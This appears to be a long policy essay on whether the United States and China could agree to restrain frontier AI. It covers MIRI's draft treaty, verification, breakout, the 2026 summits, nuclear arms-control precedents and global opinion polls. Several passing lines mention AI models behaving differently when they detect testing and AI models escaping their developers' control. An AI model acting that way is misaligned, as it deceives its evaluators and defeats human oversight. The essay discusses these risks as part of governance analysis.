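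MIRI president Nate Soares and founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that they argue much less fully in the book that a treaty is the best remedy, or that it has to come now. Scher and colleagues do address the timing, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous and that the longer governments wait, the more chips there will be to find.

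Their draft limits the computing used to train a model. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (single steps of arithmetic) and requires inspectors' approval for any above 10^22. This is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not retrain them heavily.

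The milder scenario limits how capable AI systems can be. This would allow years of useful progress, but both governments would have to trust the same capability tests, and some models already behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. An AI as good as a top human expert could also do AI research. By 2035, inspectors would have to monitor how people used existing models as well as which new ones they trained.

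A cap on computing, the central idea of the earlier draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap five years from now would match one that takes 243 times as much computing today.

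Scher and colleagues would therefore also stop research on more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips, while allowing research on uses such as medical diagnosis. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they believe that without them even home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

One part of the draft already looks dated. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI before it could automate AI research, and in August 2025 they thought existing models could not yet contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, according to Amodei, AI was increasingly building its successors. A treaty signed now would need to control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring use is more invasive and might become impossible.

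They also consider how many countries need to take part. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, another country might reach the frontier in a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join, and would deny AI chips to those that refuse. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips come from, could accept inspections without becoming a member, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

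One proposed first step is for the American and Chinese leaders to promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. This would not slow AI development, but it would let each government see whether the other keeps a small promise.

### How inspectors would look for cheating

Under the MIRI draft, verification begins with the chips. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. Inspectors would monitor the sites continuously, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP.

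Large data centers are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a secret data center with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

Forbidden research would be harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview them and track where they work, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, adds sting operations and automated code reviews. Even so, a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers might escape notice.

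Surprisingly, the draft agreement would let either the United States or China block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. Such inspections need the consent of every member of the executive council, and at first those two countries are the only members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The other side could still learn something from a refusal, and each country would keep its own spies and satellites. But a government could delay an inspection without openly breaking the agreement.

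Inspections also carry a risk even when nobody cheats. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to reassure a rival often reveal enough to help it attack. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is less severe for superintelligence, since its huge training centers look different from most civilian AI projects and governments could keep military computers elsewhere. This is convincing for a limit on training, but if inspectors also had to read researchers' code and see what an army asked its AI to do, inspections would again risk revealing enough to help a rival attack.

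### Breakout, enforcement and the way out

Breakout is when a party leaves or cheats on an agreement and races to build the capability it forbids. Suppose a country needs a six-month head start to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival discovers the project after two months. The rival then has four months to restart its own work or stop the cheating. If a one-month head start is enough, the rival discovers the project too late to do either.

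*Agreements Have a Clock* reaches a similar result for two countries with equally good AI. Their agreement holds only if the lead a cheater would need is long enough for the other country to respond. So people who think a lead of weeks would be decisive have the strongest reason both to want an agreement and to doubt that it would last. Those who expect power to shift slowly can accept slower inspections, but they have less reason to fear a race. The paper also finds that if both countries do the same amount of safety research during the pause, cooperation becomes more valuable and breaking the agreement less tempting.

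The MIRI draft leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, but this makes breakout faster. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need ten years or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of today's AI in the meantime. Scher and colleagues judge that these benefits are worth the risk if inspections are good and governments are willing to act on what they find.

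A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. If the answer did not satisfy it, the council could call for sanctions or order the suspect to give up chips. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centers, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The threat of force might deter a small country, but using force against the United States or China would risk nuclear war despite that promise. Katzke and Futerman expect that force would rarely be necessary, because a government that understood the danger would not want to cheat. That would require both governments to keep believing in the danger for decades, even under new leaders who had no part in the agreement.

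Restraint also needs a way to end. The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Its restrictions might end once researchers had spent years solving problems of AI control and agreed that their methods worked. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or destroy its large clusters first. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to do that after a quarrel serious enough to make it leave.

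*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers several ways to end restraint, including a fixed time limit and a period without AI-related incidents. It identifies START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty was set to last 15 years, and the Soviet Union collapsed before it expired. A fixed date, like 2040 in the milder scenario, is easy to check and gives both governments something definite to accept. But it doesn't depend on whether anyone has learned to control superintelligence, and as the date approached, each country would have reason to prepare for a sprint.

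### Sabotage and shared projects

Two other options don't require both countries to agree to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose one of them, deterrence by threatened sabotage. A government that expected its rivals to hack its AI project, and if necessary attack its data centers, might not try to dominate the world with AI. Unlike nuclear deterrence, the threat has to work before the weapon exists, so each side must judge how close the other is to building it. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. They also warn that fear of a sudden shift in power could make governments quick to strike in a crisis. A government that guessed wrong could start a war. If the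 threat did work, however, neither country could gain a decisive advantage, and the choice between two dominant powers would not arise.

A shared project would let the countries build advanced AI together. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which Katzke and Futerman cite, would make one international institution the only place in the world where advanced AI could be developed. With no rival to beat, its scientists could take their time, and every member could share the benefits. But the members would still have to solve the control problem, and Scher and colleagues object that an international body knows no better than a company how to do that. Scher and colleagues would consider a global project only after a long halt. The members would also need to prevent any one of them from stealing the results. The project might make breakout more dangerous than it would be under a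 pause, because a country that stole the consortium's best model would start from the frontier instead of from old technology. That risk would be lower if Washington and Beijing could each run the model only with the other's consent.

### What restraint leaves unsolved

A pause may only postpone the question of who leads. In the tables above, each country scores 50 when both pause because each still has an even chance of winning later. The follower may even gain from the delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that if countries slow down only late in AI's takeoff, the follower can catch up with the leader while both have very powerful AI. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. For a defender of the comparative-risk reply, that loss is serious if it gives China a better chance of winning the contest after the pause.

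But postponing the question can change the answer. Researchers would have more time to learn how to control AI, and citizens would have more time to decide who should command it. The rulers would change too. By the end of 2040, Xi Jinping would be 87 and the United States would have had at least two presidents after Trump. The new leaders might be better or worse, so this turnover is a reason to wait mainly for people who think the present leaders are unusually bad or who expect institutions to improve.

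A pause would not help people whose governments already repress them. The CCP could keep using existing AI to surveil the Uyghurs, because the MIRI draft treaty restricts only new models. A treaty might even give the party a new justification for monitoring its scientists.

Enforcement could also concentrate power. Governments would know where every large cluster of chips was, decide who could train a model, and question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, which would be far worse. This is a good reply if the agreement prevents superintelligence. If the agreement failed after 20 years, the world might face both superintelligence and governments with new surveillance powers.

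Critics of American hegemony might not welcome joint restraint either. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would decide what AI research the rest of the world could do, and could use force against countries that never agreed to the rules. They would control much less than a country with a decisive advantage would, and each could veto the other. But Brazil and India would have no vote unless the United States and China both agreed to add them to the council. Until then, they could recommend changes to the treaty, but only the United States and China could adopt those changes.

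## Judging whether the United States and China could reach and keep a bargain

Washington and Beijing would have to agree on AI rules for themselves before they could set any for Brazil or India. Since 2024 they have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by one American official's account, to keep people involved in major military decisions, but none of this limits AI development.

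A bargain that did limit it would have to meet four conditions. Both governments must prefer both keeping the bargain to neither keeping it. Each must be able to check on the other. If one cheats, the other must be able to recover before the cheating becomes decisive. And each leader needs enough support at home, from legislators, generals, companies and eventual successors, for the bargain to survive a crisis or a change of government.

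A bargain can still work if it does badly on one test but well on another. If breaking a promise would gain a country almost nothing, it hardly matters that nobody can check whether the promise is kept. A cap on the most powerful AI leaves much less room for weak verification, because a country that cheated successfully might gain a decisive advantage.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office. But when Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this agreement in their published accounts of the meeting.

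Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start government talks on it, the first since Trump's return to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. But Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by "strategic stability", with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine.

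Negotiators met again on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that some people compared it to the Cold War hotline. At the summit, the leaders approved the channel and set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

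Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the two governments would use the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same outlet's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that they made no commitment to slow AI development.

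On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

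### What the official texts oblige anyone to do

Each government published a list of results from the September summit. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to extracts from it in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", planned the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to create a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same items but uses the term AI instead.

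The difference in names could make a bargain ambiguous. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a term Trump dislikes because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list does not mention this. When a reporter asked about it, China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). It did not say that China would adopt the term. In the new American usage, "super intelligence" covers ordinary chatbots as well as AI far more capable than people. If the two governments agreed to limit "super intelligence" without defining it, each could break the limit as the other understood it and still claim to have kept its word.

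As written, the September texts commit the two governments to hold one more exchange and to build a channel. Neither text defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an AI escaped its developers' control in either country, that country's government could decline to tell the other without breaking the agreement.

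The Shenzhen understanding is vaguer still, because Bessent described it in more than one way. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, but the second would allow it as long as a general had ordered the operation.

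The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military AI. Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, but Washington can't easily hold Beijing to a promise that Beijing has not published. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Both governments did put the Lima statement in writing, though it covered much less.

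### Why the easy agreements came first

The table applies the four tests to the agreements so far and to a possible cap on the most powerful AI.

| Bargain | Shared interest | Ability to check | Cost of being cheated | Support at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Strong | Very poor | Low, since a cheat gains little | Easy to get |
| Incident channel | Strong for accidents that could spread | Poor, since silence may mean there is nothing to report | Usually low | Easy to get |
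| Humans involved in military AI decisions | Mixed, since machines react faster | Very poor, since software is invisible from outside | Possibly high in a war | Untested |
| Cap on the most powerful AI | Disputed | Good for large data centers, poor for research | Possibly decisive | Weak in Washington, unclear in Beijing |

Success with the nuclear statement and the incident channel is weak evidence that the United States and China could agree on a cap. Those two measures were easy to agree on because neither government would lose much if the other cheated. They are still worth having, because a warning about a dangerous model could save lives, and officials who have dealt with each other over small matters may find it easier to negotiate over large ones.

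The disagreement over shared interest is mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and how much winning is worth, and less about whether a catastrophe would hurt both countries. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also professed AI's value for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. Trump was still saying in September that whoever wins AI wins, and he has little reason to accept a cap unless he also thinks the race could end with no winner.

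Trump would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, which President Carter could not get for the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty after signing it in 1979. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next one can drop it, as Trump dropped the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Presidents have also left ratified treaties, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Chinese negotiators therefore have reason to ask whether an American promise will hold after Trump's term ends in January 2029. Xi does not face an election or an independent legislature, which makes it easier for him to make a promise and for him or his successor to abandon it.

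AI companies would normally resist a cap, but this source of American opposition has weakened. In September, both Amodei and Altman announced slowdowns at their own companies. Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure from American rivals should justify recklessness. Amodei still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, so his support for going slower depends partly on what China does.

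### Does a lead help or hinder a deal?

Anthropic argues that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects a lead to give democracies more influence over AI safety in China and better terms from authoritarian governments.

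According to this argument, a government that is far behind has little chance of winning, so it gives up less by agreeing to stop. The leader can offer things the follower wants, such as chips or access to its models, and can threaten to withhold them. The leader also risks less if the follower cheats.

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead when both countries stop, and either could cheat for four months before the other noticed. The American lead would shrink to eight months if China cheated and grow to 16 if the United States did. If the two had been level when they stopped, cheating would have given either one a lead of only four months. An American lead therefore makes the bargain safer for the United States but more dangerous for China, which also has to agree to it.

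Critics of lead-seeking concentrate on Beijing's side of this calculation. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that is behind has to fear losing control much more than an equal rival would before it will agree to a mutual pause. The leading country may not want to pause either. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This suggests that the lead, which was supposed to bring China to negotiate, has made the American president less interested in an agreement.

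Critics say chip restrictions add to the problem because Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China down. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. If that happened, Washington could no longer bargain by offering or withholding chips. Bessent has already noticed that China orders few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tries to build its own, though he thinks China's chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, offering H200s may be losing its value faster than threatening to withhold better chips.

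The events of 2026 don't strongly support either view. Washington tightened its chip rules on a Monday, and that Thursday Xi still met Trump and urged closer coordination on AI safety, so restrictions have not destroyed Beijing's willingness to talk. But the American lead of several months has not produced any limit on AI development. Anthropic could reply that it wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, which nobody has tried. The talks have also been too modest to test how much trust remains, since neither government has asked the other to give up anything important.

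### Arms control with a lead and without one

Nuclear history offers a longer record. In June 1946, the United States had the largest lead possible, as the only country with atomic bombs. That month the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with the American plan, mentioned earlier, for international control of atomic energy. Under the plan, no country could veto punishment for cheating. The United States meant to keep its bombs until inspections were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

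The plan failed as the critics would predict. It would have stopped Soviet research while the Americans kept their bombs for a time and retained the knowledge of how to make them. Stalin had already ordered a crash program to catch up. However, he might have rejected any plan that let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, so the size of the American lead may not explain the failure.

In 1963 the United States still had more than six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but this time the two countries agreed to set up the hotline and to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. This gives some support to Anthropic's view, since a large American lead did not prevent a deal. But both countries could still test underground and build weapons without limit, so the Soviet Union remained free to catch up. When President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range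 missiles and bombers in January 1964, the Soviet Union rejected it.

The Soviet Union accepted a freeze on long-range missile launchers only after it had built up its forces. Talks with the United States began in 1969, and in 1972 the two countries froze their launcher numbers for five years and strictly limited missile defenses. By then the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, though fewer warheads. This is the best evidence for the critics' claim that a country that is behind will not accept a cap until it has nearly caught up.

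The same agreements also show how a country that is ahead in a technology can be tempted to leave it out of a bargain. The United States was ahead in missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the negotiators put no limit on them. A few years later the Soviet Union was fitting such warheads to its own, larger missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications more carefully. Because the United States is ahead in AI research, its negotiators might be tempted to exempt that research from a bargain today.

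Defenders of Anthropic's view have good examples too. In 1969 the Senate approved an American missile-defense system by a single vote, partly because supporters thought it would help in negotiations. Soviet leaders feared American technology in this field and agreed to limits on such systems. In 1983 the United States began deploying new medium-range missiles in Western Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out, but they returned in 1985, and two years later the countries agreed to destroy all their missiles of that class. The arrival of a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was also a major reason for that agreement.

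In both cases the United States got a deal by giving up much or all of what had put pressure on the Soviet Union. It had done something similar with warships in 1921. It could outbuild Britain and Japan, but Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large American ships, half of them still under construction. The resulting treaty left the United States level with Britain and ahead of Japan. Even this generous opening did not make the bargain permanent, because Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.

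These cases suggest that what the leader offers to do with its lead may matter more than the size of the lead. The United States could plausibly use a lead in AI to win an agreement if it were willing to give up part of that lead, for example by slowing its own companies first or selling China better chips in return for inspections. An agreement meant to preserve the whole lead forever would be much harder to win. Amodei's September proposal comes closer to giving up part of the lead than his original entente strategy did.

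But the comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. A country with 1,000 long-range missiles gains little from a few dozen more, so rough parity in the 1970s was fairly stable. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months might become decisive, and parity could be the most dangerous time. Waiting for China to catch up would then be a poor way to get an agreement. Also, by 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could easily count each other's missile silos by satellite, which was impossible in 1946. Better checking may therefore explain part of what looks like the effect of parity.

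### Is either government sincere?

Xi has consistently called for cooperation. At the White House in September, he said that the two countries should each use their strengths rather than guard against each other, according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). An American official could fairly observe that chip controls are a way of guarding against China, so cooperation on Xi's terms would give Beijing something it wants anyway. A country that is behind has an interest in asking the leader to slow down and share.

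A country can call for cooperation out of self-interest and still be sincere. After 1946 the Soviet Union demanded a ban on atomic bombs while it hurried to build its own. Those demands suited a country that was behind, but it later accepted real limits when it was roughly level with the United States. Chinese commentators also see weakness in American offers to talk. Asia Times reported their claim that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. If each side reads such offers this way, both will learn to hide their interest in a deal.

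A government's conduct can be better evidence of its intentions than its speeches if it involves a sacrifice that a government cooperating only for tactical reasons would not make. The clearest case would be a limit on something China does well. China has far more factories that could make drones and robots than the United States does, so an offer to restrict its own autonomous weapons would be hard to explain as a trick to slow the Americans down. China offered to give up less in 2018, when its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them.

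Inspections would be another good sign, especially if Beijing accepted them at its largest data centers without first demanding an end to chip controls. A government order that made Chinese companies delay a dangerous model while American companies were still ahead would also be a good sign, because a government that wanted only to catch up would have no reason to give one. Not seeing such an order would be weaker evidence, since companies that are behind may not yet have a model dangerous enough to delay.

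It also matters whether Beijing keeps talking during disputes over other issues. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, Beijing suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. At Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan. If Beijing stops responding on the AI incident channel after the next arms sale, Washington will know it cannot count on the channel in an emergency.

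Beijing can apply the same standard to Washington. A leading country that wanted only to keep its rival quiet would offer talks, sign nothing that slowed its own companies, and tighten the restrictions on its rival's. That fairly describes American policy in November 2026. In one interview, Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding and argued that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Someone who supports both positions can reasonably say that a lead gives America time to be careful. Beijing would have more reason to believe this if Washington named the limits it would accept on its own models and the chip restrictions it would lift in return for inspections.

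The incident channel could test both governments earlier and with less at stake. Suppose an American company lost control of a model for a few days and stopped it before anyone outside noticed. Reporting this to Beijing would embarrass the company and the president, and might reveal something about how the model worked. If Washington reported it despite this, Chinese officials would have evidence of American good faith. A Chinese report about a DeepSeek or Alibaba model would be just as informative to the Americans.

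## Finding where trust enters the judgement

If Washington warned Beijing about an AI accident, Chinese officials would learn something about American good faith. But some parts of the comparative-risk reply concern what a government would do with power it does not yet have. Those parts can't be tested in this way before governments have to choose, so anyone who accepts them is relying partly on trust.

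### What the reply asks people to take on trust

Amodei proposes sharing AI's benefits with countries that join his coalition, and Aschenbrenner proposes a promise not to interfere in China. A leading country could make either promise sincerely while it still needed other countries' cooperation, but once its lead was decisive, nobody could make it keep the promise.

Democracies have broken promises in this position. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land three years later. American courts were functioning throughout, but the Supreme Court did not rule until 1980 that the government owed the Sioux more than $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

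A leader can reduce the need for trust by giving something up before it becomes dominant, for example by letting allies share control of its largest data centers. Anthropic describes at length the influence a lead would bring, but does not describe any limit the leader would accept.

The reply also relies on American institutions to restrain a president who has more power than any before him, and their record so far is mixed.

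Many people who give the reply assume that China's promises can't be trusted. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the former British prime minister Liz Truss wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by" anything agreed there. A writer in the South China Morning Post accepted that she might be right, but thought Britain was right to invite China anyway. Beijing's conduct in Hong Kong partly supports Truss's view. But unreliable promises are mainly a reason to insist on inspections. They are also a problem for Amodei and Aschenbrenner, whose plans both end in a bargain with Beijing. If the CCP can't be trusted at all, only force could make it keep that bargain, and the plans come closer to what critics call hegemony.

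Lastly, the reply asks listeners to believe that the people making it are not just protecting their own interests.

### How opinion varies by country

*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. In 25 of those countries, more people had a favorable view of China than of the United States (Pew Research Center, 2026). More people had a favorable view of the United States in only six.

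| Country | Favorable view of the US | Favorable view of China |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 15% | 90% |
| Indonesia | 29% | 72% |
| Nigeria | 63% | 78% |
| Canada | 33% | 44% |
| Britain | 41% | 46% |
| Brazil | 47% | 46% |
| Philippines | 56% | 40% |
| India | 45% | 23% |
| Japan | 50% | 11% |
| Israel | 81% | 19% |

Since 2023, the median favorable rating of the United States has fallen from 58% to 36% in the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year, while China's has risen from 32% to 46%. In the same countries, a median of 31% trust Xi to do the right thing in world affairs, compared with 21% for Trump, though confidence in both leaders is low everywhere in Europe.

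The Democracy Perception Index shows a similar pattern. The polling firm Nira Data surveyed 94,146 people in 98 countries in March and April (Aris, 2026, *Global democracy perception of US collapses*). On a scale from -100 to +100, the global rating of the United States fell from +22 in 2024 to -16, while China scored +7. Europeans rated both countries negatively, with the United States at -35 and China at -14. The two surveys disagree about France, where Pew found more favorable views of China and the index showed a preference for the United States, so a single country's figure deserves some caution.

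Neither result is about AI, but Pew did ask about AI in early 2025, in a survey of 25 countries that included the United States and 28,333 adults outside it (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The United States was ahead of China, but Pew asked the question before much of the fall in America's general ratings. Trust in the United States to regulate AI is closely connected to general opinion of the country. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it.

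### What these opinions are evidence of

Surveys are good evidence about consent. Defenders answer the charge of hegemony by saying that other countries would join a democratic coalition freely. A government can join against its voters' wishes, but this is politically risky, and the country may leave the coalition after the next election. The Democracy Perception Index asked people in 97 countries whether they wanted American military bases on their soil, which is probably the closest thing in either survey to joining such a coalition. Supporters clearly outnumbered opponents only in Puerto Rico, Poland, Israel and South Korea.

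Opinions also reflect experience. India, Japan and the Philippines have territorial disputes with China and prefer the United States, while Canada and Mexico have faced Trump's tariffs and threats and prefer China. A decisive advantage would put every country within easy reach of one power. Filipinos' views of Beijing and Canadians' views of Washington may therefore be a better guide to life under dominance than the views of Nigerians, who are far from both. The pattern has exceptions. Malaysia also has a maritime dispute with China, but 75% of Malaysians view China favorably.

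Surveys are much weaker evidence about how China would use dominance, because nobody has lived under it. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% told Pew that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, and 45% said this of China. Respondents were comparing a country that has long been able to interfere almost anywhere with one that hasn't had that ability.

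People can also be wrong about the facts. In Mexico, 35% say the Chinese government respects its people's personal freedoms and only 20% say the same of the American government, although both Freedom House and V-Dem rate China far lower. Some respondents may be answering based on which government they dislike more. Across all 36 countries, the United States still leads on this question, by 39% to 26%.

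A 38-point drop in two years is also too fast to reflect a change in a country's basic character. It came amid tariffs, threats against Greenland and an American-Israeli war against Iran, which Cyprus Mail's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026) describes as deeply unsettling to America's alliances in Europe. If AI becomes decisive only in 2040, these ratings will be long out of date by then.

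Huang's *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?* attributes the new ranking more to a fall in America's favorability than to a surge in China's. A Canadian, for example, could lose faith in Washington without learning anything reassuring about Beijing.

### The Chinese reply

When Science and Technology Daily responded to Anthropic's paper in June, it explicitly set aside the merits of the proposals and discussed what Anthropic stood to gain. It attributed three aims to the company: to make Chinese companies look dependent on American technology, to use the US government's power against them, and to win more customers abroad. It also objected that a technology company should not advise governments on how to contain China, and pointed out that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year.

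None of this shows that the proposals are bad. The complaint that Anthropic is outside its field is also weak, because governments need advice from people who build AI, and hiring analysts is a sensible way for the company to learn about the other subjects involved.

But the newspaper's price figures suggest a better argument than the one it makes. It cites an analysis in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to use as comparable OpenAI models and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, Chinese AI companies sell only to a narrow group of autocracies. A hospital in Kenya that now uses a cheap Chinese model would have to pay more or go without. Supporters of the controls could reply that cheap models bring Chinese influence and weaker safeguards, but the hospital might still prefer to decide for itself. Anthropic's paper does not account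 for what the hospital would lose.

China's official position is about who should make the rules. In September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for the United Nations to have a central role in "a fairer and more equitable global AI governance system", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). This is a serious argument about legitimacy, though it also suits a country that is behind. Its main weakness is that it equates fairness among governments with fairness among people. A UN body would give a vote to the CCP but not to Chinese citizens, and China could veto any Security Council attempt to enforce the rules against it.

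### Countries that want neither leader

A Brazilian could agree that CCP dominance would be worse than American dominance and still want neither, because two competing powers have to bid for other countries' support. In the 1950s and 1960s, India got a steel plant from the Soviet Union and large shipments of food from the United States. Under a single dominant power, it would have had to take what it was offered. But the same competition helped devastate Vietnam and Angola, so the argument is weaker for countries that the rivals fight over.

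Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that dozens of countries share Britain's anxiety about depending on a few foreign suppliers, and recommends that they build public technology together instead of each trying to be self-sufficient. The objection is that they have little to build with. When advisers to Andy Burnham, then about to become Britain's prime minister, talked of moving away from a US-centered AI strategy, UnHerd (2026) asked who Britain was supposed to turn to, given that the United States and China dominate AI.

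Burnham's answer is to seek rules for whoever leads. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
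- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed something similar, a global compact with human oversight and limits on criminal uses, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*.

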